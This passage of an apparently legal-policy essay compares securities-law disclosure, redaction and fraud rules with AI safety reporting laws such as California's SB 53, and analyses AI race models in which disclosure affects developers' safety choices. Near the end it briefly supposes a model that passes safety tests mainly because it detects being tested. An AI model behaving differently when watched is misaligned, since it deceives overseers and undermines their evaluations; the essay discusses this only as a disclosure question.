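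The exception is useful because readers learn what the missing number means without learning the number. An AI developer reporting on a cyberattack test could similarly leave out the method the model used but still say how often the attack worked, how much help the model needed and whether the safeguards stopped it.

Companies can also hide details by combining figures. American accounting rules require a company to report results for each of its main segments, based on how its top manager reviews the business. It can combine segments with similar economic prospects, products, customers and methods, and group most small ones under "all other." When the accounting standard-setters wrote these rules in the 1990s, they refused to add an exemption for competitive harm because it would have let many companies avoid the rules. Even so, aggregation can hide the results of a large business. Alphabet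 did not publish YouTube's advertising revenue until February 2020, when it reported about $15 billion for 2019.

Combining numbers into one figure is riskier when they measure danger. If a model scores 10 percent on four biology tests and 80 percent on a fifth, its average is 24 percent, which might not alarm anyone. An investor can often work with a total because profits in one business offset losses in another. A low score on one test doesn't offset a high score on another, so a developer should report each dangerous ability separately.

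### Rules that require prompt disclosure but allow delay

European and Australian companies need broader exceptions because they have a broader duty to disclose. In the EU, Article 17(4) of the Market Abuse Regulation lets a listed company delay publishing inside information if it meets three conditions. Immediate publication must be likely to harm the company's legitimate interests, for example by exposing an invention before the company has protected it. The company must be able to keep the information confidential. Since June 5, 2026, the third condition has been that the information must not contradict the company's latest public statement on the subject. Before then, the delay had to be unlikely to mislead the public.

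The company decides for itself whether it meets these conditions, and it can delay disclosure for as long as it meets them. Once it publishes the information, it generally has to notify the national regulator of the delay and explain it, though some countries require the explanation only on request.

The new condition would work well for AI. A developer that said in March that its model could not help anyone attack a power grid, and found in May that it could, would have to correct the statement immediately, while a developer that had said nothing could wait. This would discourage developers from making reassuring statements that they might have to take back, which seems an acceptable drawback.

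Australia's Listing Rule 3.1A also sets three conditions for withholding information. The information must belong to one of five categories, which include trade secrets, unfinished negotiations and matters too uncertain to announce. It must be confidential, and a reasonable person must not expect the company to disclose it. The company first decides whether the exception applies, but the exception ends if the exchange decides that the information has leaked. Even while the exception applies, the exchange can require a statement from the company if investors are trading on a false impression.

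Under European or Australian rules, Texas Gulf could probably have kept quiet while it bought land, but the newspaper reports of April 11 would probably have ended that right because the secret was getting out. In the United States, it could still have declined to comment. The European and Australian approach is better for a public-safety law, because once rumors of a dangerous ability are circulating, criminals may already be looking for it, and silence mainly hurts the people who could defend against it by keeping them uninformed.

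IFRS S1, an international standard for sustainability reporting, has an exemption that lets a company withhold commercially sensitive information about an opportunity, but not about a risk. The exemption applies only if the information isn't already public, disclosing it would seriously reduce the benefit of pursuing the opportunity, and describing the information more generally wouldn't avoid the problem. The company must say that it has used the exemption and check at every reporting date whether it still qualifies.

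This is close to what an AI law needs, since a developer has a better claim to secrecy about what it hopes to sell than about what might injure people. But an ability the developer hopes to sell is sometimes also dangerous. A model that can design an effective drug, for example, may be able to design an effective poison. The developer would have to disclose the danger in general terms, even though a competitor might learn something about the drug business from the disclosure.

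### When the government decides what stays secret

Companies also hold information that would help a foreign government. Securities law has special rules for such information, and under each of them a government official decides whether the company may withhold it.

Section 13(b)(3) of the Exchange Act can excuse a company that is helping a federal agency with a national security matter from the duty to keep accurate books and maintain accounting controls. The head of the agency must issue a specific written directive under presidential authority. The directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing. Each year, the agency must send a summary of its directives to the congressional intelligence committees.

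Rule 0-6 forbids companies to put classified information in their filings. A company can't classify its own business plans, however. If it leaves something out under this rule, it must file a statement from the relevant agency saying that the information is classified or that a decision is pending.

The Attorney General can delay a company's Form 8-K report on a cyber incident by finding that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by another 30, then by a further 60 in extraordinary circumstances involving national security. Any delay beyond 120 days needs the SEC's approval.

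Companies seldom say they have received such a delay. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had taken call and text records covering nearly all of its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and the company reported the theft on July 12, 84 days after learning of it. The department also approved a delay for F5, which makes networking and security software. F5 reported a breach by a foreign state in October 2025, 67 days after discovering it. These delays gave investigators time to work but left customers without a public warning during those weeks.

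### What the AI laws let developers remove

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact the safety frameworks and transparency reports it must publish where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must keep the full text for five years.

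The nearest equivalent in securities law is the self-redacted contract. In both cases the company makes the redactions itself and tells readers where or why it made them. California requires a redaction to be "necessary," whereas a company filing a contract need only show that it habitually keeps such information private. California also requires the developer to give a reason specific to the redaction, so a standard notice on the first page would not be enough.

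SB 53 has no rule against redacting material information, so a developer could remove the most important finding in its report if publishing it would expose a trade secret or help an attacker. The SEC's rule against such redactions would need changes to work here, because the most important part of a report could be the steps a model took to break into a bank, which nobody should publish. The law could let the developer withhold the steps but require it to report the result, as companies do when they withhold an executive's performance target.

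SB 53 also lets the developer decide what national security requires, so a company might cite it to remove a paragraph that no official has read. Developers may understand the danger better than most officials, but they also have reasons to hide an embarrassing result. A federal agency should confirm any national-security redaction within a short period, as one must under Rule 0-6.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 gave officials better access. A developer could redact the safety protocol it published, but on request it had to show the attorney general and the state's homeland security division a copy with only the redactions that federal law required.

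The EU's Code of Practice also separates the public version from the regulator's. The AI Office gets the full safety frameworks and model reports. Companies also publish summaries where this is necessary for dealing with systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. This resembles confidential treatment because the regulator can compare the two versions, but companies don't need the regulator's permission to make cuts.

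| What stays secret | Nearest device in securities law | Who has the full text | When the secrecy ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages redacted under SB 53 | Self-redacted contract | The developer, for at least five years | No set date |
| Details left out of EU public summaries | Confidential treatment | The company and the AI Office | No set date |
| Incident reports and internal-use summaries sent to California | Request to withhold a document from the public | The state office that receives them | No set date |

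### Reports the public cannot request

Redaction applies to documents a developer publishes, but many AI reports go only to officials, and a journalist could request those under a public records law. A company can ask the SEC to withhold information it has submitted, but the request creates no right to secrecy. The agency must still apply the Freedom of Information Act if somebody asks for the document.

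SB 53 goes further by exempting incident reports, internal-use summaries and certain whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act altogether. An official doesn't have to consider whether a particular report is still sensitive, and a report the state received in 2026 will remain exempt in 2046 unless the legislature changes the law.

There is a good argument for exempting these reports from public-records requests. Developers may write more candidly if competitors can't request the reports, and officials don't have to judge technical secrets one at a time. But the exemption also hides what the officials did, so a reporter would struggle to find out if the state had received a clear warning and ignored it.

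Beginning in January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will combine and anonymize the information and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because few developers are large enough to train frontier models, readers may be able to guess which one a detailed account describes, so the office may have to keep the report vague.

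The rules for sharing reports within government also vary. California officials can pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks. That provision does not mention the summaries of risks from internal use, which Cal OES must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. A health department might be the best judge of a developer's biology assessment, but the statute does not clearly allow it to see the summary. By contrast, a company seeking confidential treatment from the SEC must agree in advance that other agencies and Congress may see the text.

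New York state agencies can withhold trade secrets, as well as commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. The EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and the EU's general rules on access to documents protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. This public-interest exception would suit California because it would allow the release of an old report that showed a serious failure by the state or the developer.

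### Checking redactions and ending them

The most important omission from SB 53's redaction rule is a review of the redactions by someone outside the company. The developer must keep the unredacted text, but the provision does not say who may read it. The attorney general, who enforces the Act, could presumably demand it in an investigation. But investigations usually start after something has gone wrong, and an improper redaction that nobody suspects may never lead to one.

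A regulator could discourage most abuse by checking a sample of redactions. Reviewing all of them would be slow and might require more technical staff than a state could hire. If the regulator checked one redaction in ten at random, a developer with 20 improper redactions would have an 88 percent chance of having at least one examined (1 − 0.9²⁰). The chance would be only 10 percent for a developer with a single improper redaction, so the regulator should also check every redaction that removes a whole test result.

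Developers could reasonably object to sending a state office details of how their models find weaknesses in critical software, because that would make the office a target for spies. For the most dangerous material, inspectors could read the full text on the developer's premises and take away only a note of whether the redaction was justified.

The rule also needs an expiry date. A developer may discard the full text after five years and never has to publish it, so someone who suspected in year six that the developer had hidden a warning might find the evidence gone. Under a confidential-treatment order, by contrast, a company loses its protection unless it acts before the order expires.

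Business secrets lose value over time. In 1934 a House committee, quoted by the Second Circuit in the Texas Gulf case, remarked that only a few decades earlier people had considered a balance sheet a trade secret. Secrets can lose value much faster in AI, where a training technique that gives one developer an advantage this year may be common practice within two years. A trade-secret redaction could therefore expire after 18 months unless the developer gave the regulator a new reason to keep it.

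It would be reckless to automatically publish material redacted for public safety or national security, because some of it, such as instructions for making a pathogen, would still be dangerous after every competitor knew about it. The regulator should instead review these redactions again at the 18-month date. It could extend the secrecy but would have to record why. The developer should keep the full text for as long as any part of it remains secret, and for five years after that.

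## What competitors learn from filings and how it affects a race

Rules that let a company redact a contract or delay an announcement assume that competitors read its disclosures and profit from them. Economists have studied when a company prefers not to disclose information, what rivals do with its filings, and whether the industry gains or loses. In most of this work, the harm from informing a rival is commercial. But if companies are racing to build something dangerous, one company's report can also change how carefully the others work.

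### When a company would rather say nothing

Suppose every company could prove its value to investors for free. The most valuable companies would do so, and investors would then think less of those that stayed silent. The best of the silent companies would then gain by disclosing too, and so on, until only the worst had nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling (Smith, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*). Real companies withhold a great deal, so something must stop the process.

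In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia suggested that companies don't disclose everything because of proprietary cost, the loss they suffer when competitors learn from a disclosure. In his economic model, a manager knows what the company is worth and wants the highest possible share price. The manager can stay silent, or disclose the truth and lose a fixed amount. *Discretionary Disclosure*, a set of slides on the paper by Zhu (2015), explains that investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the news is bad or just not good enough to justify that loss. The manager therefore discloses only news that is better than a certain threshold.

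If *x* is the company's value, *c* the cost of disclosure and *T* the threshold, then the threshold solves

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T].

The left side is what a company at the threshold is worth after disclosing. The right side is the average value of the companies that stay silent, which is what investors will pay for any one of them.

Suppose companies are equally likely to be worth anything from $100 million to $200 million, and disclosure costs $15 million. Companies worth less than some threshold T stay silent, so investors pay the average value of a silent company, (100 + T)/2. A company worth exactly T does equally well either way, so T − 15 = (100 + T)/2. T is therefore $130 million, and a silent company sells for $115 million. A company worth $180 million discloses because it is still worth $165 million afterwards. A company worth $120 million stays silent because disclosure would leave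 it with $105 million. A company worth $102 million also stays silent and sells for more than it is worth.

In this example, 70 percent of companies disclose. If the cost doubled to $30 million, the threshold would rise to $160 million and only 40 percent would disclose. Verrecchia's own version uses a bell curve and allows for investors who dislike risk, but the threshold still rises with the cost. The cost may fall as a secret gets older, which could be one reason companies announce some news late.

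A mandate forces the 30 percent of companies that had withheld information to disclose it, which lowers all their valuations, but by very different amounts. A company worth $128 million falls from a valuation of $115 million to $113 million, while one worth $102 million falls from $115 million to $87 million. Both would probably tell lawmakers that they were protecting secrets from competitors. The second has far more to gain from hiding its weakness, but lawmakers can't easily tell which kind of company is complaining.

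Managers may also stay silent when disclosure has no proprietary cost, if investors think they may have nothing to disclose. In the same example, if disclosure is free and there is an even chance that the manager has no information, managers who know their company is worth less than about $141 million would stay silent, because investors couldn't distinguish them from uninformed managers. Similarly, a developer that publishes no biology result may have a bad one or may never have run the test. The duty to test proposed earlier would rule out the second explanation.

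### When good news is the problem

Verrecchia assumes that disclosure costs a company the same amount whatever it reveals. Smith doubts this assumption where competitors change their plans in response. The effect of disclosure depends largely on whether good news for one company encourages or discourages its rivals. If a company reveals that it has found a cheaper process that nobody can copy, its rivals may cut back, so it gains twice by announcing it. If it reveals strong demand for a product they all sell, its rivals will expand.

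News of a new AI ability shows that one developer is ahead, which may persuade a weaker competitor to give up. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists signaling strength and driving out cautious competitors among the reasons that companies reveal research progress. But the news also shows that the ability is achievable, so developers who had doubted it may start spending on it. Regulators may also respond by imposing restrictions or demanding more tests.

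The result is very different if rivals and regulators react most strongly to the best news. Suppose a company worth more than $180 million would lose $80 million by disclosing, while any other company would still lose $15 million. The most valuable companies now stay silent, which raises the price investors pay for a silent company from $115 million to $145 million. The threshold for disclosing therefore rises to $160 million for the other companies, and only those worth between $160 million and $180 million disclose.

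In 1990, Alfred Wagenhofer modeled a company whose good news can provoke somebody into harming it, and found that the company may withhold both its worst and its best news. If AI developers behaved this way, their voluntary reports would leave out their weakest and most capable models. Lawmakers concerned with public safety should worry about the missing reports on the most capable models. OpenAI's early announcement about GPT-6 Astra shows that developers do not always behave this way.

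### What rivals do with each other's filings

Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020), in *Information Flows among Rivals and Corporate Investment*, measured how often companies download their competitors' filings. The SEC's EDGAR database logs the internet address behind every download, so they could match addresses to 579 public companies and count how many of each rival's filings each company downloaded between 2004 and 2015. In most of the 252,370 combinations of reader, rival and year, the reader downloaded nothing, because the study counted even minor competitors as rivals.

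Companies that downloaded more of a rival's filings were more likely to buy it. An increase of one standard deviation in downloads was associated with 55 to 61 percent higher odds of an acquisition the following year. An acquisition would still be unlikely, since odds of 1 to 1,000, for example, would become about 1.6 to 1,000. Downloads rose in the three months before a deal became public and peaked in the month of the announcement.

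Heavy readers of a rival's filings also moved closer to the rival in their spending on equipment and research, but their products became less similar to the rival's. They seem to have used the filings to judge how much to invest, then invested in something different. Anthropic's competitors can now read the size of its computing commitments in its prospectus. On this evidence, they may be more inclined to match the spending than to copy the product.

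The study cannot show that reading the filings changed any company's decisions, since a company that already plans a takeover will naturally read about its target. Bernard and colleagues found that when Congress cut federal spending after 2011, government contractors' downloads of rivals' filings fell by about 59 percent compared with other companies'. This is good evidence that companies read more when they have something to invest in, but weaker evidence that reading leads them to invest. The sample also leans toward large, profitable companies and misses most foreign rivals, because few of them file with the SEC.

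### The price of keeping rivals out

Some companies redact their filings to keep competitors from learning too much. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone 2016) describes a study of 2,199 companies that went public between 1996 and 2011. Boone wrote the study with Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson while she was an economist at the SEC. About 40 percent of the companies had redacted at least one important contract, and these tended to be younger, spend more on research and face more competition.

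Shares in a newly listed company usually jump on the first day, by about 21 percent on average in this sample. The jump is money the company could have raised by charging more. It was about seven percentage points larger for companies that redacted parts of their filings, after allowing for other known influences. A company selling $100 million of shares would give up roughly another $7 million to the first buyers. Over the next three years, however, the redacting companies were more profitable and grew faster than others in their industries.

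Verrecchia's reasoning roughly predicts this. Investors pay less for shares when a company withholds information, and the company accepts the lower price when keeping the secret is worth more. Insiders at the redacting companies were also slower to sell their shares, which suggests that the companies weren't hiding bad news. But the companies chose whether to redact. A promising company that is hard to value might be more likely to redact its contracts, and its share price might jump on the first day for the same reason, so the redaction would explain less of the price than it seems to.

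### One company's loss and its industry's gain

A company that complains about proprietary cost is counting only its own losses. If a disclosure costs it $10 million and lets five competitors earn $3 million more each, the industry is $5 million better off. But the company may decide not to do the research next time, which would leave competitors nothing to learn from.

*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) measured both effects in Europe. EU law makes limited-liability companies publish their accounts, but each country may let private companies below a certain size publish much less, and that size differs between countries. An industry can therefore have many companies reporting in full in one country and few in another. To isolate the effect of the law, the study applied every country's limits to the same Europe-wide range of company sizes,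 instead of to the sizes of that country's own companies.

In up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018, requiring another 10 percent of an industry's companies to report was associated with a 5 percent fall in the share of companies that innovated, for example from 40 companies in 100 to 38. The average company also spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending did not fall because a few companies, probably large ones, spent more. Companies that had to report innovated less, while others, such as their competitors and customers, innovated more.

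Until 2007, Germany barely enforced these rules, and only 5 to 10 percent of limited-liability companies complied. A reform raised compliance to more than 90 percent. Total spending on innovation did fall in Germany, at least within local markets. Many of these markets contained only one or two small companies, which had to reveal their own information but had few or no local competitors to learn from. They had reason to fear that competitors would read their filings, since Breuer and colleagues cite a survey in which 48 percent of European private companies admitted downloading a competitor's accounts.

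The European evidence doesn't apply directly to AI. The largest European companies always had to report, so the rules newly exposed smaller companies, and the benefits went mostly to big ones. The American AI laws place their main duties on the largest developers, so if competitors benefit in the same way, the gains may go to smaller developers and to foreign ones that the laws don't reach. Accounts also reveal which markets are profitable, which a capability report doesn't, so the European findings are only indirect evidence of what publishing a test score would do.

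### A race in which safety slows you down

In all of these studies, a competitor that learns something useful at worst takes money from the company that disclosed it. The possible harm is different if the competitor responds by cutting corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) describes such a race mathematically.

A number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. The enmity between teams, *e*, ranges from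 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When μ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by taking risks, but when μ is small, a reckless team can beat a more skilled one.

The race is easiest to follow when every team's capability is public. Call the leader's advantage over the second team Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of success if it wins. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore compete only if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader prevents this by setting its safety at exactly Δ/*e*, or at 1 if its advantage is large enough.

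With an enmity of 1 and an advantage of 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Raising the advantage to 0.8 lowers that chance to 20 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the other two cases similarly, by finding the safety level that no team would want to change given what the others do. The last column below applies when μ is too small for any winner to reach full safety. In the middle row, *x* is the team's own capability.

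| What each team knows | The winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Only its own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Everybody's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] |

For larger values of μ the formulas are longer. Here are the results for two teams in three different races:

| Two teams | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everything is public |
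|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), skill matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5), skill matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Moderate enmity (e = 0.5), skill matters little (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but no disclosure law can produce it, because a developer that tests its models knows roughly how good they are. A law can only move developers between the last two columns. Publication makes the first two races more dangerous and the third safer. Armstrong and colleagues summarize their result as more information meaning more danger, which is a stronger claim than their formulas support.

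Publishing capabilities makes a race more dangerous where skill matters a lot. If capabilities are private, mainly weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. Once capabilities are public, even a very strong leader cuts its safety if it sees a rival close behind. Where skill matters little, every team takes large risks when capabilities are private. Publication can help in that case, because a second-place team with only moderate enmity toward the leader may see that catching up isn't worth the danger.

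This race is very simple. It ends in one move, all the teams dislike each other equally, and learning about a rival's ability doesn't help a team copy it. Real reports may help teams copy each other, which would narrow the gap between them and, in the public case, make the leader less careful. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the reason they differ.

### Wide gaps and close races

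*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states racing to use a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for everyone. These states also trade safety against performance, and the paper compares the same three situations, where capabilities are unknown, private or public. It adds the idea of a decisive race, where a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

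Economists often model a contest between two rivals with performance *a* and *b* by assuming that the first wins with probability *a*ᵈ/(*a*ᵈ + *b*ᵈ), where *d* is the decisiveness of the contest. A rival with a 10 percent lead wins 52 percent of the time when *d* is 1 and 72 percent when *d* is 10. A state therefore has much more reason to skip a safety test for slightly better performance when *d* is 10.

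Emery-Xu and colleagues find that information can have two opposing effects on competition between states. If states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they learn that they are nearly level, a small sacrifice of safety could decide the outcome. The effect of a report therefore depends partly on its contents, which a legislature cannot know when it writes the law.

In Armstrong's model, a leader with a big advantage uses it to improve safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) suggests that a confident leader may race instead. It considers governments that must choose between pausing completely and racing on with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Uncertainty can discourage racing in this model because nobody is sure of winning, and a report that confirmed one side's lead could remove that uncertainty. Whether a leader slows down or races on probably depends on how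 much it expects to gain by finishing first, and the two models make different assumptions about that.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models companies that face a shared risk of disaster, which grows as they advance the technology. When the risk is high compared with profits, each company wants to stop if and only if the others stop. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding on and hoping another will quit first. In this case, better information about what rivals are doing would help. A developer that had really paused a training run would want its rivals to be able to confirm it.

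### Fear of a rival nobody can see

People who favor openness also argue that secrecy makes rivals look more dangerous than they are. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that one side's reasonable precaution can look like aggression to the other, and that what one culture accepts as strategic ambiguity can look like deception to another. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that a race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Together, these claims describe a loop in which secrecy causes fear, which leads to racing and then to more secrecy.

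In Armstrong's formula, a leader that underestimates its lead can greatly increase the risk of disaster. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.4 but believes it is ahead by only 0.1. It will choose a safety level of 0.2, which gives an 80 percent chance of disaster. If it knew its true lead, it would choose 0.8, and the chance would fall to 20 percent.

Verrecchia's threshold gives a reason to expect that kind of mistake. In the first example, the companies that disclosed were worth $165 million on average, compared with $150 million for all companies. A careful reader corrects for the companies that didn't disclose, but an executive or politician who sees only impressive announcements from a competitor may not. A mandate would also reveal disappointing results, some of which would be reassuring.

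The argument for openness holds when the fear is exaggerated, but sometimes the rival really is close behind. In that case, publication would replace a vague worry with a justified one. A frightened rival may also refuse to believe a reassuring report, particularly one from a company or government that would benefit if others slowed down. Nobody can know in advance whether the truth will be calming, so it is unwise to write a rule that assumes it will.

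### A report that a developer is behind

If a compulsory report shows that a developer's newest model is far weaker than its competitors', the developer may lose customers and investors. The leaders learn that they have time to spare, which in Armstrong's model of an AI race lets them be more careful. Securities law would treat the harm to the developer as a private loss and might let the developer withhold some of the details, even though publishing them could make everyone safer.

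The developer that has fallen behind may react badly, though. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that, among people playing a simplified race, those who fell behind took more risks and those ahead took fewer. This result needs repeating because it came from an exploratory analysis, and the preregistered comparison was not borne out. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) is more optimistic about some races between states. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the weaker side isn't very capable, the weaker side does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

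The leader could also offer something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a deal in which the weaker side agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Both sides would need a fairly accurate idea of how far apart they were before they could agree on terms.

### Who should get the report

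In the earlier example, a disclosure cost one company $10 million and earned its competitors $15 million, a net gain of $5 million for the industry. If the disclosure alarmed one competitor into cutting short its safety testing, and this added a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage, the expected cost would be $500 million, a hundred times the industry's gain. If it instead reassured the competitor and reduced the risk by the same amount, the public would gain an expected $500 million. The company's $10 million loss is small compared with either effect.

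This is a reason not to let the developer decide what to disclose, even though securities law largely lets companies decide what to redact from their own contracts. A developer will want to hide a result that embarrasses it, even if the result would calm its rivals, and to publish one that impresses investors, even if rivals respond by rushing. A law can't sensibly ban such announcements, since that would also keep the results from the public, but it doesn't have to require them.

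The problem is smaller for models that are already on sale, because competitors can test them directly and learn little more from the capability scores in a system card. For unreleased models, confidential reports have an advantage. If only the regulator knows that two developers are nearly level, neither developer has a new reason to hurry. In California and New York, most information about internal models already goes to officials in confidence. The confidentiality is meant to protect trade secrets and security, and avoiding added pressure to race is an unintended benefit.

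Confidential reports also have drawbacks. They do nothing to correct exaggerated fears, especially abroad, because a Chinese developer can't be reassured by a report it never sees, such as one sent to a California office. A regulator may leak the information, or reveal it by suddenly imposing restrictions on one company. The regulator's government may also want its country to win the race, and could respond to news of a foreign lead by telling domestic developers to speed up.

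A law could treat information about precautions differently from information about capabilities. Developers would publish what safeguards they use and whether they have paused a training run, because in a race like the one in *Racing to Ruin* each company is waiting to see if the others will stop. An independent party would have to confirm the pause. Detailed scores for unreleased models and any evidence of how the developer compares with others would go to the regulator. The public would still get a general description of a serious danger, on the terms discussed earlier.

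The regulator would then be tempted to pass on only the good news. If it saw that the leading developer was a year ahead, it could tell that developer to take its time. But after it had done this a few times, developers would learn that it spoke up whenever the gap was wide, and they would infer from its silence that the race was close. This is the same unravelling as before, with the regulator in the manager's place. The regulator would do better to decide at the start either never to comment on who is ahead or to publish a rough comparison on fixed dates, whatever the result. Never commenting is safer when a small lead could decide the race, and publishing on fixed dates is safer when developers are more afraid of each other than they need to be.

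## How false or incomplete reports are caught and punished

A reporting rule does little good if a company can profit from lying in its report. Securities law deters lying partly through the SEC and partly through investors, who can sue for the money a false statement cost them. The American AI laws give no comparable role to people endangered by a false safety report. They rely on state officials, and the fines those officials can seek are small compared with the largest developers' revenue.

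### What investors have to prove

Most securities fraud suits use Rule 10b-5, the SEC's 1942 ban on false and misleading statements, which the shareholders in *Basic* and *Matrixx* also used. An investor who sues must prove that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about a material fact;
- it knew this, or was reckless about whether the statement was true;
- the statement was connected with buying or selling a security;
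- the investor relied on it;
- the investor lost money;
- the falsehood caused the loss, and not something else such as a general fall in the market.

Few investors read company filings, so most suits would fail if investors had to prove they relied on what the filings said. In *Basic*, the merger case, four of the six justices let courts presume reliance. They reasoned that the share price in an active market reflects a company's public statements, so anyone who trades at that price relies on those statements indirectly. A pension fund can therefore sue over a statement its managers never read.

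Proving what the company knew is usually harder. Since 1995, investors filing suit have had to describe facts that strongly suggest the company acted knowingly or recklessly, generally before it has to hand over any internal documents.

Section 11 of the Securities Act is stricter, but it applies only to a registration statement such as an S-1. The company is liable for a material error even if everyone there believed the statement, and buyers usually don't have to prove that they relied on it. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably. Anthropic could therefore owe damages for an honest mistake in its S-1 about how its models behave. But buyers can claim section 11 damages only if the shares fall below the offering price.

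### Silence and half-truths

Investors are in a weaker position when a company says nothing. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a sulfur limit, starting in 2020, that would reduce demand for this oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings, although Item 303 of Regulation S-K requires companies to report known trends likely to affect their results. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage. Its shares fell about 41 percent, and an investor, Moab Partners, sued.

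In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (April 2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a "pure omission" does not violate paragraph (b) of Rule 10b-5, which deals with statements, even if another rule required the company to disclose the fact. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of a child who eats a whole cake. Telling his parents that he had dessert is a half-truth, which the rule covers, while saying nothing is a pure omission. The Court did not decide how to tell when a company's statement is a half-truth.

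Patterson Belknap's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* notes that the SEC can still act against a company that leaves out required facts, and that investors can sue under section 11 if the omission is in a registration statement.

Suppose a listed developer discovers that its model behaves well in safety tests mainly because it detects that it is being tested. If the developer says nothing about safety, investors can't sue it under Rule 10b-5(b). If it announces that the model passed every test, it has probably told a half-truth, which the rule prohibits. California can fine a large developer that leaves the results of its risk assessments out of a transparency report, even if everything in the report is true.

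### Signatures, audits and tips

A lawsuit can take years, so securities law also gives people in and around the company reasons to stop a false report before it comes out. An executive who knowingly certifies a false annual or quarterly report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if the violation is willful. Congress set these penalties in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Executives who have to sign a report are more likely to ask their staff for evidence first, but SB 53 does not require anyone to sign.

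Outside accountants check the annual figures against contracts, bank records and the company's internal controls. The company pays its auditor, which is an obvious conflict of interest, so in 2002 Congress created a board to inspect auditing firms. Financial auditors have detailed accounting standards to apply. Someone auditing a system card could confirm that the developer ran the tests it reported, but no equally settled standards exist for how hard the developer should have tried to bring out a dangerous ability.

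The SEC also pays for tips. A person whose information leads to penalties and repayments of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. In the year to September 2026, the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, an average of about $2.4 million, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

The same figures show how much public enforcement can vary. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions that year, 40 percent fewer than two years earlier, although its leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases. Investors can sue no matter how active the SEC is, so the system depends less on who runs the agency.

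### Forecasts of what a model will be able to do

Congress worried in 1995 that companies would stop publishing forecasts if investors sued whenever one was wrong, so it created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and plans for new products. A company is protected if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong. It is also protected if the investor can't prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false.

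The safe harbor applies only to private suits, and it excludes initial public offerings and companies that do not yet file reports with the SEC. Anthropic could not use it for the forecasts in its S-1, but it can use it for forecasts it has made since listing. OpenAI cannot use it while it remains private.

The safe harbor for forecasts may not protect a developer's statement about what a model will be able to do if the model has already been trained. Suppose a developer says in March that a model due in June will be unable to help anyone attack a power grid. The statement is a forecast if the developer has not trained the model yet. But if training ended in February, the model already has that ability or lacks it, even though it has not been tested, so a court could treat the statement as a claim about a present fact.

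A warning can also mislead if it describes something as a possibility after it has already happened. Shareholders sued Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when, they alleged, it already knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court let the suit continue in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without a decision. A developer would take a similar risk if it warned that its models "may" recognize tests when its staff had already seen them do so and it had never told the public.

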